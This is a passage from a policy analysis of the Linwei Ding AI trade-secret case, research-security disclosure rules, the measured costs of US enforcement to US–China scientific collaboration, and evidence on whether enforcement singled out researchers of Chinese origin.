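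Judge Vince Chhabria let the theft convictions stand but was unconvinced by the espionage ones. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* reports that, at a hearing after the trial, he told prosecutors they had never linked the thefts to Ding's hope of working with Chinese state bodies. Their evidence of that hope came from September 2023 onwards, but the thefts they had argued to the jury ended in April. Prosecutors replied that Ding could have had the plan as early as May 2022, and that his December 2023 download was part of the same crime. Chhabria doubted that they had presented the download to the jury as a theft.

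Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage on August 20, 2026. He wrote that the trial evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The charge failed even though Chhabria had earlier ruled that the espionage law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft.

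On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing his conviction.

On October 19 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four investment entities under a law against significant theft of American trade secrets. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that the department cited Ding's promise to reproduce Google's technology in China. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, had funded Zhisuan and taken a stake in it. Beijing strongly opposed the sanctions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

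Google lost control of its secrets, but the convictions don't establish that anyone in China received them. The jury did not have to decide whether anyone had, because taking the secrets was itself a crime.

### Whether a disclosure rule would have stopped Ding

A disclosure rule would probably not have prevented the first uploads. They began before the earliest email about the Rongshu job, although Ding and the company may already have been talking. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the thefts began while a Chinese company was courting him. Even if Ding already had an offer, he was unlikely to report it while copying his employer's files.

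Google already had a stricter rule than a disclosure requirement. Ding's employment agreement forbade outside work that was directly related to Google's business or conflicted with its interests, and the company told employees to report remote work from abroad. Ding persuaded a colleague to scan his badge while he was abroad, so he probably would not have answered an annual questionnaire honestly.

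If Ding had answered honestly in June 2022, Google could have prevented about ten months of copying. Google would have gained much less by finding out later without his help. Rongshu's head introduced him to investors as chief technology officer on April 17, 2023, which is also the last date in the theft charges. If Google had heard about that meeting the next day, it would have been too late to prevent the thefts for which the jury convicted him, but Google could still have recovered the files before he founded Zhisuan.

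Information about his outside work did help expose the theft. On December 8 Google knew he had uploaded files, but it left his access in place after he signed the statement. When it learned about Zhisuan three weeks later, it searched his history and found the rest. The investigator could have asked on December 8 whether he had any other job and checked the answer against company records and investor events. A false answer would have been a good reason to doubt his account of the files.

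Ding applied to the Shanghai talent program months after the thefts he was charged with. In his application, he told officials that his product would give China computing infrastructure on a par with the international level. The program may have offered him a way to profit from the secrets, but there is no sign that it prompted him to take them. This also complicates the usual account of talent programs. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, describes economic espionage as a significant part of the Thousand Talents Program.

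### When the rival is another American company

Engineers can also take secrets to a nearby competitor. Google had lost secrets this way from its self-driving car project. Its sister company Waymo accused Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on the project, of downloading about 14,000 files before he left in January 2016 to found a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought later that year. Waymo sued Uber, and in 2018 Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million to settle the case. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing one document and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, longer than Ding's sentence, but President Trump pardoned him before he served it.

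Frontier labs now make similar accusations against each other. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired away employees to obtain secrets about xAI's Grok models. OpenAI denied the allegation. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the original complaint because xAI had not alleged enough about OpenAI's own conduct, but allowed xAI to amend it. Employees may take files without their new employer wanting, receiving or using them, just as a Chinese start-up may hire an engineer without knowing what is on his laptop.

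A rule on concurrent appointments would do little about these disputes, which mostly involve people who leave one job for another. A list of restricted Chinese institutions would do nothing about them. The company that loses the secrets may suffer as much commercial damage if they go to San Francisco as if they go to Shanghai. The danger to everyone else depends on what the secrets are and on how the new holder uses and guards them. If an engineer took a list of working jailbreaks to another US lab, that lab would probably not want to attack anyone, but a hacker could then steal the list from either lab.

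### MI5's warning to British academics

On September 30, 2026, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, issued an alert about the China General Technology Research Institute. It warned that more than 100 UK-based academics had contributed to projects that the institute funded. China denied the accusation.

The number is large enough to justify asking each of those academics what they did and who paid for it. But it counts contributors to funded projects, not leaks or undisclosed appointments. A contributor could have held a paid post, advised a colleague or written one section of a joint paper. Some may have told their universities about the project, and some may not have known where the money came from. The count also doesn't distinguish published science from information that somebody had a duty to protect.

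British universities would need to know the subject of each project, the terms of any contract and the information each academic could access. An academic who only contributed a public dataset would need at most a warning, but one who was also testing unreleased models for the British government would need an urgent interview, even if the contribution to the Chinese project was small.

### The missing denominator

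MI5 counted ties without showing how many led to leaks. Court cases have the opposite problem, since they record alleged thefts but not the number of people who held similar posts and stole nothing. The leak rate for hidden appointments is a simple fraction:

leak rate = people with hidden posts who leaked protected knowledge ÷ all people with hidden posts

Suppose investigators knew of ten people who had held undisclosed appointments and stolen secrets. If 200 people held undisclosed appointments, that would be one in 20, but if 20,000 did, it would be one in 2,000. A ban would look much more reasonable if the rate were one in 20, but nobody could work out the rate from the ten court files alone.

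The share of hidden appointments that lead to theft depends heavily on what counts as hidden. Estimates by Michael Shannon, the former government investigator, imply that more than 700 of every 1,000 US-funded researchers have left something out of their disclosures, but only about 21 to 38 did so deliberately. The same number of thefts would produce a rate 20 to 33 times higher if only the deliberate omissions counted. Shannon's figures also cover ties other than appointments, but the gap shows that two people could easily draw opposite conclusions from the same cases.

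The numerator is uncertain too. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official, told The Wire China that Ding's behaviour resembled that of other suspects but was more blatant, because he advertised Google's software to investors. Someone who sends a few files to one trusted friend is much harder to catch. Known cases probably overrepresent careless thieves and people the authorities were already watching because of their ties to China.

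Lists of espionage incidents can't show what share of people with undisclosed appointments steal anything, however many incidents they include. CSIS, a Washington think tank, keeps a list of reported Chinese espionage. Among the incidents where it could identify the culprit and the motive, 46% involved hacking, 54% were attempts to get commercial technology and 29% were attempts to get military technology. The list is useful for comparing methods, and it suggests that many spies don't need a job at the target institution.

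Even a reliable leak rate for staff with undisclosed posts would need to be compared with the rate for similar colleagues who have no outside post. If 1% of each group leaked secrets, undisclosed posts would be a poor predictor of leaks. Staff with disclosed posts should form a separate group, since comparing them with staff whose posts are undisclosed would show whether concealment itself is a warning sign. The comparison should also match people by their access to protected knowledge, because a researcher with access to model weights could leak more than one who works only on published papers, whether or not either has a second job.

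### Data that would help

The most direct method is a random audit. Several labs and universities would choose staff by lottery, search for each person's outside posts in the same way, and check that person's records for unauthorised copying. The lottery matters because an audit that began with suspects, or with people who had Chinese names, would repeat the bias in the existing cases.

The audit would have to be large. If it found no leaks among *n* people with undisclosed posts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 such people. If 3% of staff had undisclosed posts, the auditors would need to check about 10,000 employees to find that many, which is more than most single institutions could manage.

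A cheaper study would start with confirmed thefts. For each thief, researchers would pick ten colleagues with similar jobs and access, then count how many in each group had held an undisclosed appointment. Suppose 6 of 20 thieves had held one, compared with 6 of 200 colleagues. The odds of having held an undisclosed appointment would be about 14 times as high among the thieves. That would be a strong reason to look for undisclosed appointments, although it wouldn't show that they had caused the thefts.

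Comparing dates would help to show whether undisclosed appointments lead to leaks or only coincide with them. For every confirmed leak, an employer could record when the copying and the outside post each started, whether the person had reported the post, what was taken and whether anybody else received it. If the copying usually came first, as it seems to have done in Ding's case, stricter disclosure rules would prevent less than their supporters hope. But asking early about outside work could prevent a lot of copying if it usually began months after people took hidden posts.

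Funders already hold some of the evidence. The NIH could publish, without names, how many of its completed reviews found that protected information had left the institution, how many found that only open research had gone abroad, and how many found only paperwork problems. The scientists it asked about are not a random sample, and biomedical research differs from AI, but these counts would still be a better basis for estimating a leak rate than the few cases that went to court.

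All of these methods would miss some leaks, such as a working jailbreak that a professor repeats from memory in a seminar abroad, so the measured rate would be a minimum.

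## What enforcement has cost in research and collaboration

Several teams have tried to measure how much the American crackdown harmed research and collaboration, but nobody has measured how much protected knowledge it kept from leaking. The teams found that US scientists with Chinese co-authors lost influence, that fewer Chinese students came to the United States for doctorates and that joint papers fell by nearly a fifth. It is much harder to say how much of this came from investigations and prosecutions, because relations between the two countries were already worsening and the pandemic followed. In AI, most of the leading Chinese researchers who were already in the United States have stayed.

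### Separating enforcement from everything else

A scientist's output can fall for many reasons, so a drop after 2018 proves little by itself. Economists usually deal with this by a method called difference-in-differences. They take a group that enforcement probably affected and a similar group that it probably didn't, and compare how much each one changed:

effect = change in the affected group − change in the unaffected group

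The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general cut in research funding. The estimate is wrong if something other than enforcement affected one group more. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved in parallel before 2018, but not whether they would have continued to do so without enforcement.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to life scientists in the United States after the NIH began its inquiries. The affected group was 35,140 senior scientists who had written at least one paper with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group was 78,086 who had foreign co-authors but none in China. The table shows the average number of citations each scientist later received for the biomedical papers they published in a given year.

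| Group | Papers from 2015–2018 | Papers from 2019–2021 | Later figure as a share of the earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authors in China | 341.9 | 127.5 | 37.3% |
| Foreign co-authors, none in China | 105.8 | 44.1 | 41.7% |

Both groups' figures fell steeply because recent papers have had less time to collect citations. If the first group had kept 41.7% of its citations, like the second, it would have averaged about 143 instead of 127.5, so it fell short by roughly 10.5%. The study's estimate, which also adjusts for the scientists' ethnicity and earlier productivity, is 10.1%. The number of papers fell by only 2.1%, or about one paper every eight years for someone who publishes six a year.

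The two groups had followed similar trends before the inquiries, and the gap opened in 2019. Scientists with Chinese partners didn't make up the loss by working more with people in other countries.

### What the missing citations mean

Jia and colleagues could not tell whether citations fell by 10% because the papers were weaker or because other scientists had become less willing to cite them. Fewer citations from China may explain part of the fall. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, found that after 2016 scientists in China cited American work less, relative to British work. American scientists with Chinese co-authors probably have more readers in China than other American scientists do, and so had more citations to lose.

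It is also uncertain whether the NIH's inquiries caused the fall. By mid-2021 the agency had asked about 214 scientists, while the affected group numbered 35,140, so most of any effect must have come through scientists who were not under investigation. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists to find out how that might happen. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of those had all but closed the laboratory. Others could legally have continued working with Chinese partners but thought a reporting mistake would be too dangerous. They lost access to graduate students and equipment when they gave up those partners, and some had to change their research topic.

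Scientists at universities with publicly known investigations did no worse than scientists elsewhere. This is consistent with fear having spread across the whole country, but also with the investigations not being the main cause.

### Students who went elsewhere

Flynn and colleagues studied the whole deterioration in relations from 2016, including Donald Trump's first presidential campaign, not just enforcement. They used names to infer who was ethnically Chinese, then compared those people with everyone else in science and engineering.

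| Outcome for ethnically Chinese people, relative to others | Sample | Change from 2016 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a doctorate in the United States | 129,223 doctoral students worldwide | Down 15% |
| Taking a first job in the United States after a US degree | 50,890 graduates | Down 4% |
| Papers published per year | 273,316 US-based researchers | Down 8% |
| Papers published per year in US journals | Same researchers | Down 11% |
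| Rate of giving up publishing | Same researchers | Up 10% |

Doctoral student numbers fell more among those from top universities. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead, so the United States lost talent without stopping any knowledge from reaching China.

The student figures come from CVs that researchers chose to post on ORCID, a public website, and people who post there tend to publish more than those who don't. The estimated loss of output also rose between drafts, from up to 6% in the first version, as Fortune (2024) reported, to 8–11% in the 2025 revision. A change that large suggests that any single figure is approximate.

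The declines began in 2016, two years before the China Initiative and the NIH's first letters, which is a stronger reason to doubt that enforcement caused them. Flynn and colleagues conclude that people were reacting to a climate of hostility more than to any formal policy. Prosecutions may have made that climate worse, but these data can't show by how much.

The two studies also disagree about scientists without ties to China. Flynn and colleagues found that output fell about as much among ethnically Chinese researchers without such ties as among those with them. Jia and colleagues' results imply that Asian scientists without Chinese co-authors gained about 9% in citations after 2018, relative to similar non-Asian scientists. The results aren't directly comparable, because Jia and colleagues' "Asian" group includes people of Indian or Korean descent, and they measured citations rather than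 papers. Still, the disagreement makes it hard to say whether scientists' ties or their ethnicity mattered more.

### Fear and departures

For *Caught in the crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed scientists of Chinese descent and received replies from 1,304 academics at US universities. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which had campaigned against the China Initiative, distributed the survey through its members and 11 professional associations between December 2021 and March 2022. Of the respondents, 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% had considered not applying for any more, and engineers and computer scientists were more likely to say so than mathematicians and physical scientists.

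The survey probably overstates the damage. Its response rate is unknown, and people who felt harmed had more reason to reply. Respondents also knew what the survey was for. Xie and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they push the results towards exaggeration. One of the main figures, the 72% who "did not feel safe" as researchers, also combines the 51% who felt unsafe with the 21% who were unsure, according to the 2022 preprint of *Caught in the Crossfire*.

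A smaller survey organised at the University of Michigan had a known response rate of 32% and found just as much fear, with 59% of its 295 respondents not feeling safe. But only 32% of them had thought about moving to Asia, compared with 46% in the larger survey. The finding on fear therefore looks reliable, but the figures on leaving are less so.

Of the 445 people who wanted to avoid grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, and 66% worried that their work with Chinese partners would bring suspicion. An agency could relieve much of the first fear with little effort by promising not to punish honest mistakes that researchers correct.

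Xie and colleagues also tracked departures, counting scientists with Chinese surnames who began their careers in the United States and later published only from abroad. SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre, summarises the study in *Reverse Brain Drain?*, which reports that annual departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. Departures increased by 75% after the China Initiative began, and the share going to mainland China or Hong Kong grew from 48% in 2010 to 67% in 2021.

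This part of the study had no comparison group, and departures were already climbing. The preprint's yearly counts of moves to China add up to 715 in 2015, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. Moves rose 49% in the three years before the China Initiative could have had much effect and 40% in the three years after. The second increase was larger in absolute terms, but percentage growth did not speed up. The counts also don't show whether scientists became more likely to leave, because the number of Chinese scientists in the United States may have been growing too.

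### The fall in joint papers

American and Chinese scientists wrote about 55,000 papers together in 2017, the peak year, and about 45,000 in 2022. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* (2025) cites these NSF figures and a separate database that shows a drop of nearly 20% between 2017 and 2024. The institute, a Washington think tank that favours a less confrontational foreign policy, wants to preserve the collaboration.

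Between 2017 and 2024, American scientists' joint papers with the European Union grew by 21%, those with India nearly doubled and those with Japan were stable. This comparison is a rough difference-in-differences, and it rules out any cause that would have reduced all American collaboration. It can't rule out causes on the Chinese side. Flynn and colleagues note, for example, that in 2020 the Chinese government stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals. China's joint papers with Europe would be a better comparison for testing such causes, because the change in Chinese policy should have reduced them too.

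Chinese scientists also need foreign partners less than they did. More than 35% of Chinese papers had a foreign co-author in 2000, but under 18% did in 2023, even as China became the world's largest producer of scientific papers.

Over a ten-year period, joint US–Chinese papers on advanced uses of neural networks fell by 54%, and those on advanced wireless technology fell by about the same amount. Joint papers on genetic links to disease rose by 78%. The Quincy Institute takes this as a sign that the two countries are separating in the fields that matter most for security. But joint papers on a method of water treatment and on urban transport, fields with no obvious secrets to protect, also fell by 46% each.

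### AI researchers who stayed and those who never came

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) found that 87 of 100 Chinese AI researchers who were in the United States in 2019 were still there six years later. The 100 were those in a sample of 675 authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019 who had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at a US institution. Ten had gone to work in China and three to other countries. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers.

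In the past, about 90% of Chinese researchers who came for a doctorate stayed long term. In a sample of only 100 people, 87% is statistically indistinguishable from that. The sample therefore shows no sign of an exodus of leading AI researchers, even though many academics told Xie and colleagues that they had thought about leaving. Those academics are a different group, and AI researchers can move to well-paid company jobs that involve no federal grant forms.

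Even a few departures can matter. The ten who moved to China include two start-up founders and five professors at top universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China in 2023 to set up Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models many American start-ups now build on. Nothing indicates that enforcement drove him out, and he might have gone home to start a company anyway.

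Sheehan and Zhuang see the danger in researchers deciding not to come to the United States, and the sample can't include those people. When researchers repeated the conference study in 2022, the share of authors at US institutions had fallen from 59% to 42%, and the share at Chinese institutions had risen from 11% to 28%. More Chinese researchers were staying in China. This could hurt American AI more than losing researchers already in the United States, but enforcement is only one possible cause. Another is the growth of good AI jobs in Beijing and Shanghai.

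### The price of checking

Risk reviews and disclosure rules cost money even when no problem is found. The Association of Research Managers and Administrators (Arma) estimated that checking foreign partners costs British universities between £9.5 million and £10.8 million a year, according to Times Higher Education's *Research security checks ‘cost universities £11 million a year’* (2023). Most universities spent up to £50,000 a year directly on the checks, and one in five spent between £50,000 and £100,000. About three quarters expected the cost to rise.

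The estimate is rough and comes from a survey of the managers who do the work. Arma had earlier suggested a range of just over £1 million to £3.4 million a year for 4,500 to 6,000 checks, as reported in Research Professional News' *Arma report finds “considerable scope” to reduce these costs through clearing house*. If the number of checks stayed the same, each one would cost about £1,600 to £2,400 based on the later figures.

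Arma proposed a national clearing house where universities could share what they had learned about foreign partners. It expected this to save 46% of the effort of checking them, or nearly £5 million a year by its highest estimate. The saving seems plausible, since many universities must be looking up the same Chinese institutions.

In the United States, COGR surveyed 25 institutions, mostly universities with medical centres, and projected that new security and disclosure rules could cost each of them an average of more than $250,000 a year. At that rate, the 220 institutions that receive over 95% of federal research money would together spend at least $55 million a year. COGR represents universities that would like fewer rules, but even its projected total is small compared with the tens of billions of dollars that the government spends on university research each year.

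The burden is heavier where there are few staff. At Northeastern University, one and a half full-time posts supported research security compliance, according to a speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025). An office that size could easily become a bottleneck if the NSF's planned ban required it to search for every listed co-author.

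None of these totals includes the research that never happens, so a university could spend less on checks while losing more research. One British manager told Arma that people were "walking away from projects" because universities could not complete the checks in time.

### Other causes of the decline

The pandemic is the most obvious rival explanation for the losses. China kept its borders closed until 2023, so a scientist with partners in Shanghai lost more than one with partners in Munich, and a difference-in-differences estimate would wrongly attribute that to enforcement. Jia and colleagues respond that the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, and that excluding papers about COVID did not change their results. They also found larger losses in fields that depended more on NIH money, a pattern the pandemic would not obviously cause. This is good evidence that the pandemic doesn't explain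 all of the losses, though it may have enlarged them in 2020 and 2021. Flynn and colleagues' data end in 2019, so the pandemic cannot have affected their results. The figures on departures and joint papers are much more likely to reflect its effects.

Visas probably matter more for AI than for most fields. In 2018 the State Department shortened visas for Chinese students in some sensitive subjects, and Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays that left students unsure whether they could finish their degrees. But the fall in doctoral enrolment began two years earlier, and Flynn and colleagues report no jump in refusals of Chinese student visas at that time. They also obtained figures from two universities, which show that applications from China fell sharply at the one in a Republican-leaning state but not at the one in a Democratic-leaning state. Students who never applied can't have been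 put off by a refusal of their own, though they may have heard about other people's difficulties. Two universities are too few to establish a national pattern.

China's growing appeal must explain some of the moves home, since these were rising well before 2018. It explains less of the drop in doctoral students up to 2019, because Chinese students became no more likely to enrol at Chinese universities. In AI, China's appeal has become much stronger since then. Researchers who want to train a leading model there now have several places to do it, up from few in 2016.

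China also makes it harder for its own AI researchers to leave. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, by May 2026 senior researchers at several private companies had to hand their passports to their employers, a practice that started at the AI company DeepSeek. The stated reason was that they might know state or commercial secrets. These limits are too recent to explain the findings of studies of 2016 to 2021, but they will distort later studies, because a Chinese engineer who doesn't join a Californian lab in 2027 may have stayed away out of fear of the FBI or because their employer held their passport.

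The Next Web also cites a Stanford University report finding that AI migration to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. That figure includes people from outside China, so American suspicion of Chinese scientists is unlikely to be the only cause.

The evidence points to a real loss that began before formal enforcement and continued during it. Jia and colleagues' 10% figure is the best estimate of what happened to scientists with Chinese partners after 2018, but it is better read as an upper limit on the effect of the NIH's inquiries in that period. The long-term loss could be larger, since projects that scientists decided not to start in 2020 would have produced papers years later.

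### Whether some ties were worth losing

Supporters of enforcement can accept all of these figures and still think the losses are justified. CSIS says that reducing Chinese access to advanced research "may be desirable for national security motivations regardless of the broader impact". *Who Pays the Price for Managing China-Related Risks in UK Universities?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists the recruitment of Western-based researchers by Chinese institutions among the ways that technology with military uses can get out. If a joint project was helping to design a better missile, ending it is a success, even if the figures record it as a loss. Flynn and colleagues also say that governments have to weigh the losses their study found against security.

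This objection is fair to raise against anyone who treats every lost paper as a cost, but it doesn't show that the right papers disappeared. The fall in joint work on water treatment suggests that many harmless ties ended too. More encouragingly, Xueying Han found that the share of federally supported papers with a listed affiliation fell by 30%. This may mean that ties to listed organisations declined faster than other ties to China, although a fall in a share is not directly comparable with a fall in a count.

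A better test would start with a random sample of partnerships active in 2017. Specialists who did not know which ones had ended would rate each for sensitivity, perhaps using JASON's test for sensitive research. Suppose they rated 30 of 300 ended partnerships as sensitive, compared with 10 of 300 that continued. The ended partnerships would then be three times as likely to be sensitive as those that continued, but enforcement would also have ended nine harmless partnerships for every risky one. Whether that was worthwhile would depend on how dangerous the 30 were.

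The test would also have to measure whether the Chinese partners slowed down. If they carried on at the same pace with other colleagues, ending the tie protected little. The evidence is mixed. Flynn and colleagues found no significant fall in output by 2019 among scientists in China who had relied heavily on American research. Jia and colleagues found that the fields with the largest estimated losses grew more slowly in both countries, and the relationship was steeper in China. The estimates by Jia and colleagues come from life scientists, and slower Chinese progress on cancer does not make Americans safer, though someone who sees science as a race might count it as a win.

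For AI, the specialists would need to rate what each project was for as well as who took part. A joint paper on guiding drones and one on finding hidden faults in a model could both count as neural-network research, but the United States might want to keep only the second.

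## Whether enforcement has singled out researchers of Chinese origin

Much of the harm from enforcement fell on researchers of Chinese origin, some of whom lost jobs or became afraid to apply for federal grants. Critics make the more serious accusation that the authorities investigated people for their ethnicity or birthplace rather than their conduct. Kim's *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021) quotes Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, as saying that prosecutors would not have charged the Tennessee engineer Anming Hu "if Hu's last name was Smith".

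A disproportionate number of cases against researchers of Chinese origin does not by itself prove that enforcement singled them out. If most people who hid a contract with a Chinese university were of Chinese origin, a fair investigator would still open most files on people of Chinese origin. Enforcement singled them out only if investigators would have ignored a researcher of another origin who had the same contract and omitted the same information from the same forms.

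### Whom the NIH and prosecutors investigated

The NIH has published the most detailed figures. *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 12, 2026 the agency had received allegations about 721 scientists and had contacted the employers of 273 of them. Of those 273 scientists, 202 (74%) had described themselves as Asian and 53 (19%) as white. The NIH records race but not birthplace, so the 202 may include people of Indian or Korean descent. China was the country of concern in 89% of the cases.

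The proportions varied with who had raised the concern:

| Source of the concern | Scientists | Asian | White | Serious violation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH staff | 135 | 78% | 19% | 81% |
| The scientist's own institution | 85 | 64% | 29% | 88% |
| FBI | 53 | 81% | 6% | 96% |

A serious violation here means hiding a grant, a talent-program award, a patent, a shareholding or another financial conflict. The FBI's cases had both the highest share of Asian scientists and the highest rate of violations. If the FBI had been passing on weak suspicions about Asian scientists, its cases should have had a lower rate of violations than the others.

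But the table leaves out the 448 scientists whose employers the NIH never contacted. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined all 657 allegations that the NIH had received by October 2024. It found that reports from institutions generally led to findings of violations, while those from the FBI and the NIH's own staff had more mixed results. The NIH probably dropped some of the weaker allegations before contacting employers.

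*Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese* (Yu, 2024) reports that the China Initiative charged 148 individuals. By MIT Technology Review's count, nearly 90% of them were of Chinese heritage. That share is weak evidence of whether prosecutors were biased, because the Justice Department chose the cases for their connection to China. The programme did not cover people who hid posts in countries such as Germany, so these defendants cannot be compared with them.

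### Trade-secret cases that failed

The Economic Espionage Act allows a better comparison because it also covers people who steal trade secrets for American companies. Kim, a lawyer, and the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, studied 276 people charged under the act between 1996 and 2020. Court records don't give ethnicity, so the researchers inferred it from the defendants' names.

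People of Chinese descent made up 16% of defendants up to 2008 and a majority from 2009. Prosecutors also had less success against them. Among defendants with Asian names, 26% were either not convicted or convicted only of making a false statement or a similar offence arising from the investigation, compared with 11% of those with Western names. For Asian Americans, the figure was about one in three.

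Kim describes these people as possibly "falsely accused". That is a fair description of some of them, but Kim acknowledges that prosecutors can also lose a sound case, for instance when a judge excludes key evidence. Kim also found that defendants of Chinese descent received average sentences of 27 months, against 12 months for those with Western names, but could not check whether the defendants of Chinese descent had stolen more valuable secrets.

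The disparities before trial are harder to explain away. Courts denied bail to 8.2% of defendants of Chinese descent and 1.6% of those with Western names, although only one of the 249 people released on bail fled. The Justice Department issued press releases about 83% of defendants with Chinese names and 51% of those with Western names. People who relied on those announcements would have overestimated the Chinese share of trade-secret theft.

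In *Red Scare?*, Fang and Li (2021) tried to separate prejudice from a real difference in crime rates by looking at how cases ended. Counting charges cannot separate the two, because prosecutors may charge more people from a group in which theft is more common. If prosecutors accept weaker evidence against Chinese suspects, however, more of those cases should end in dismissal or acquittal. Among defendants whose cases had closed by June 2021, 30 of 99 with Chinese names (30.3%) won a dismissal or acquittal, compared with 39 of 215 others (18.1%).

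A gap like this can appear even when prosecutors apply one standard to everyone. Suppose they charge anyone whose chance of conviction is at least 60%. In one group, half the suspects have a 60% chance and half are certain to be convicted, so 20% of the cases fail. In another group, every suspect has a 60% chance, so 40% fail. The test needs to compare the weakest cases prosecutors were willing to bring, but court records show only the average across all cases.

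Fang and Li offer two answers. One is a model in which thieves and prosecutors react to each other. Let *p* be the chance that a suspect is guilty and *t* the cost of a prosecution, measured against a conviction worth 1. The expected gain from prosecuting is then:

*p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* = *p* − *t*

If *p* is above *t* for some group, prosecutors pursue that group harder, which deters potential thieves in the group until *p* falls to *t*. Average and marginal conviction rates are then the same, so a lower rate for Chinese defendants means prosecutors set a lower bar for charging them. This reasoning holds only if potential thieves know fairly well how likely they are to be prosecuted. With only 10 to 15 cases a year across the country, it is hard to see how they would.

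The other answer is to look directly at borderline cases, such as those where one defendant was convicted and another cleared, or where the only punishment was probation. Chinese defendants were about 12 percentage points more likely to avoid conviction in these cases too. This test is more persuasive than the model, but it selects borderline cases partly by their outcomes, which are also what it is meant to explain.

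The failure rates also leave out the 33 people who had fled, 24 of whom were Chinese. If all of them had returned and been convicted, the rates would be 24% for Chinese defendants and 17% for others, shrinking the gap by almost half. But fleeing doesn't prove guilt. Ellen Chen Yeh, a former Texas Instruments employee, stayed in China for years after her 2008 indictment, then returned to face trial, and a jury acquitted her on every count.

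The gap in dismissals was not statistically significant before 2012 but was about 16 percentage points afterwards. President Obama promised in 2013 to do more against Chinese espionage, and pressure for results may have led prosecutors to bring weaker cases even if none of them disliked Chinese people. In a commentary published with Kim's study, former US attorney Carol Lam writes that when the Justice Department set up teams to pursue major bank fraud in the 1980s, prosecutors filled their statistics with small thefts by bank tellers. A campaign against Chinese espionage could similarly encourage prosecutors to bring doubtful cases, mostly against Chinese defendants.

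These studies are good evidence that prosecutors brought weaker trade-secret cases against Chinese defendants, but they are less informative about professors with undisclosed appointments. Only 3% of the cases in Kim's sample involved secrets from academic or government research institutions. The sample does not include Hu or the MIT engineer Gang Chen, because prosecutors never charged either with stealing secrets.

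### The reply from Chinese recruitment

Defenders of enforcement say the numbers reflect whom Beijing recruits. Valdez and colleagues write that the high share of Asian scientists is "not surprising" given the Chinese government's recruiting efforts. Chinese scientists overseas also speak Chinese and often have former classmates at the universities offering the posts. An agency that looks for hidden talent-program contracts will therefore find mostly people with ties to China, even if it ignores names and birthplaces.

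This is a good explanation for much of the imbalance, but only when investigators open a case because of a contract, an undeclared grant or some other sign of a breach. It does not justify opening a case because of something that people of Chinese origin are more likely to do innocently.

Randy Katz, a former vice chancellor for research at Berkeley, described such a case in another commentary on Kim's study. A federal agency asked Katz to investigate a Chinese-born American professor who had first attracted suspicion by writing many papers with researchers in China. Katz found an apparently honorary link to a Chinese institute and concluded that the joint work did not overlap with the professor's federal grants. The agency was not convinced. To avoid angering it, the professor agreed not to apply for funding for a time.

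Katz gives only the university's side, and accepts that the professor may have failed to report some collaborations. But the first clue was a list of published papers. Scientists who grew up in China are more likely to have co-authors there, so a search that begins with co-authors will flag many of them before anyone has evidence of a breach. The agency could just as easily have searched for papers that credited an undeclared grant. That would also have produced false leads, but each would have pointed to a possible omission.

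### What the Justice Department's review concluded

The review that ended the China Initiative did not decide whether bias had occurred. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, the speech announcing the result, Olsen (2022) called the review's purpose "forward-looking" and said its key question was whether the programme still served the department's needs. He concluded that the initiative was "not the right approach".

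Olsen acknowledged a perception of bias and said he believed that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the department's actions, but he reported no comparison of case files and no count of weak cases by ethnicity. His speech is neither an admission of profiling nor proof that none occurred.

The belief that enforcement singled out researchers of Chinese origin was widespread. In a survey by the Committee of 100 and the University of Arizona, scientists of Chinese descent were far more likely than their colleagues to feel that the government had profiled them. Feeling profiled is a harm in itself, and it makes people less willing to report their own mistakes. But scientists seldom know why an agency opened a particular case, so their answers can't establish the agency's reasons.

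### The comparison that would settle it

A study could test whether enforcement has singled out researchers of Chinese origin by comparing people from different backgrounds who had committed the same breach. It might take 200 scientists, half of them of Chinese origin, who had each hidden a paid post at a Chinese university while holding a federal grant. The posts would have to be similar in pay, length and subject. The study would then compare how many in each half the authorities had investigated, how many had lost their jobs and how many had faced charges. If the authorities had investigated 40 of the 100 scientists of Chinese origin but only 10 of the others, recruitment by Beijing could not explain the difference, because all 200 had accepted the same kind of post.

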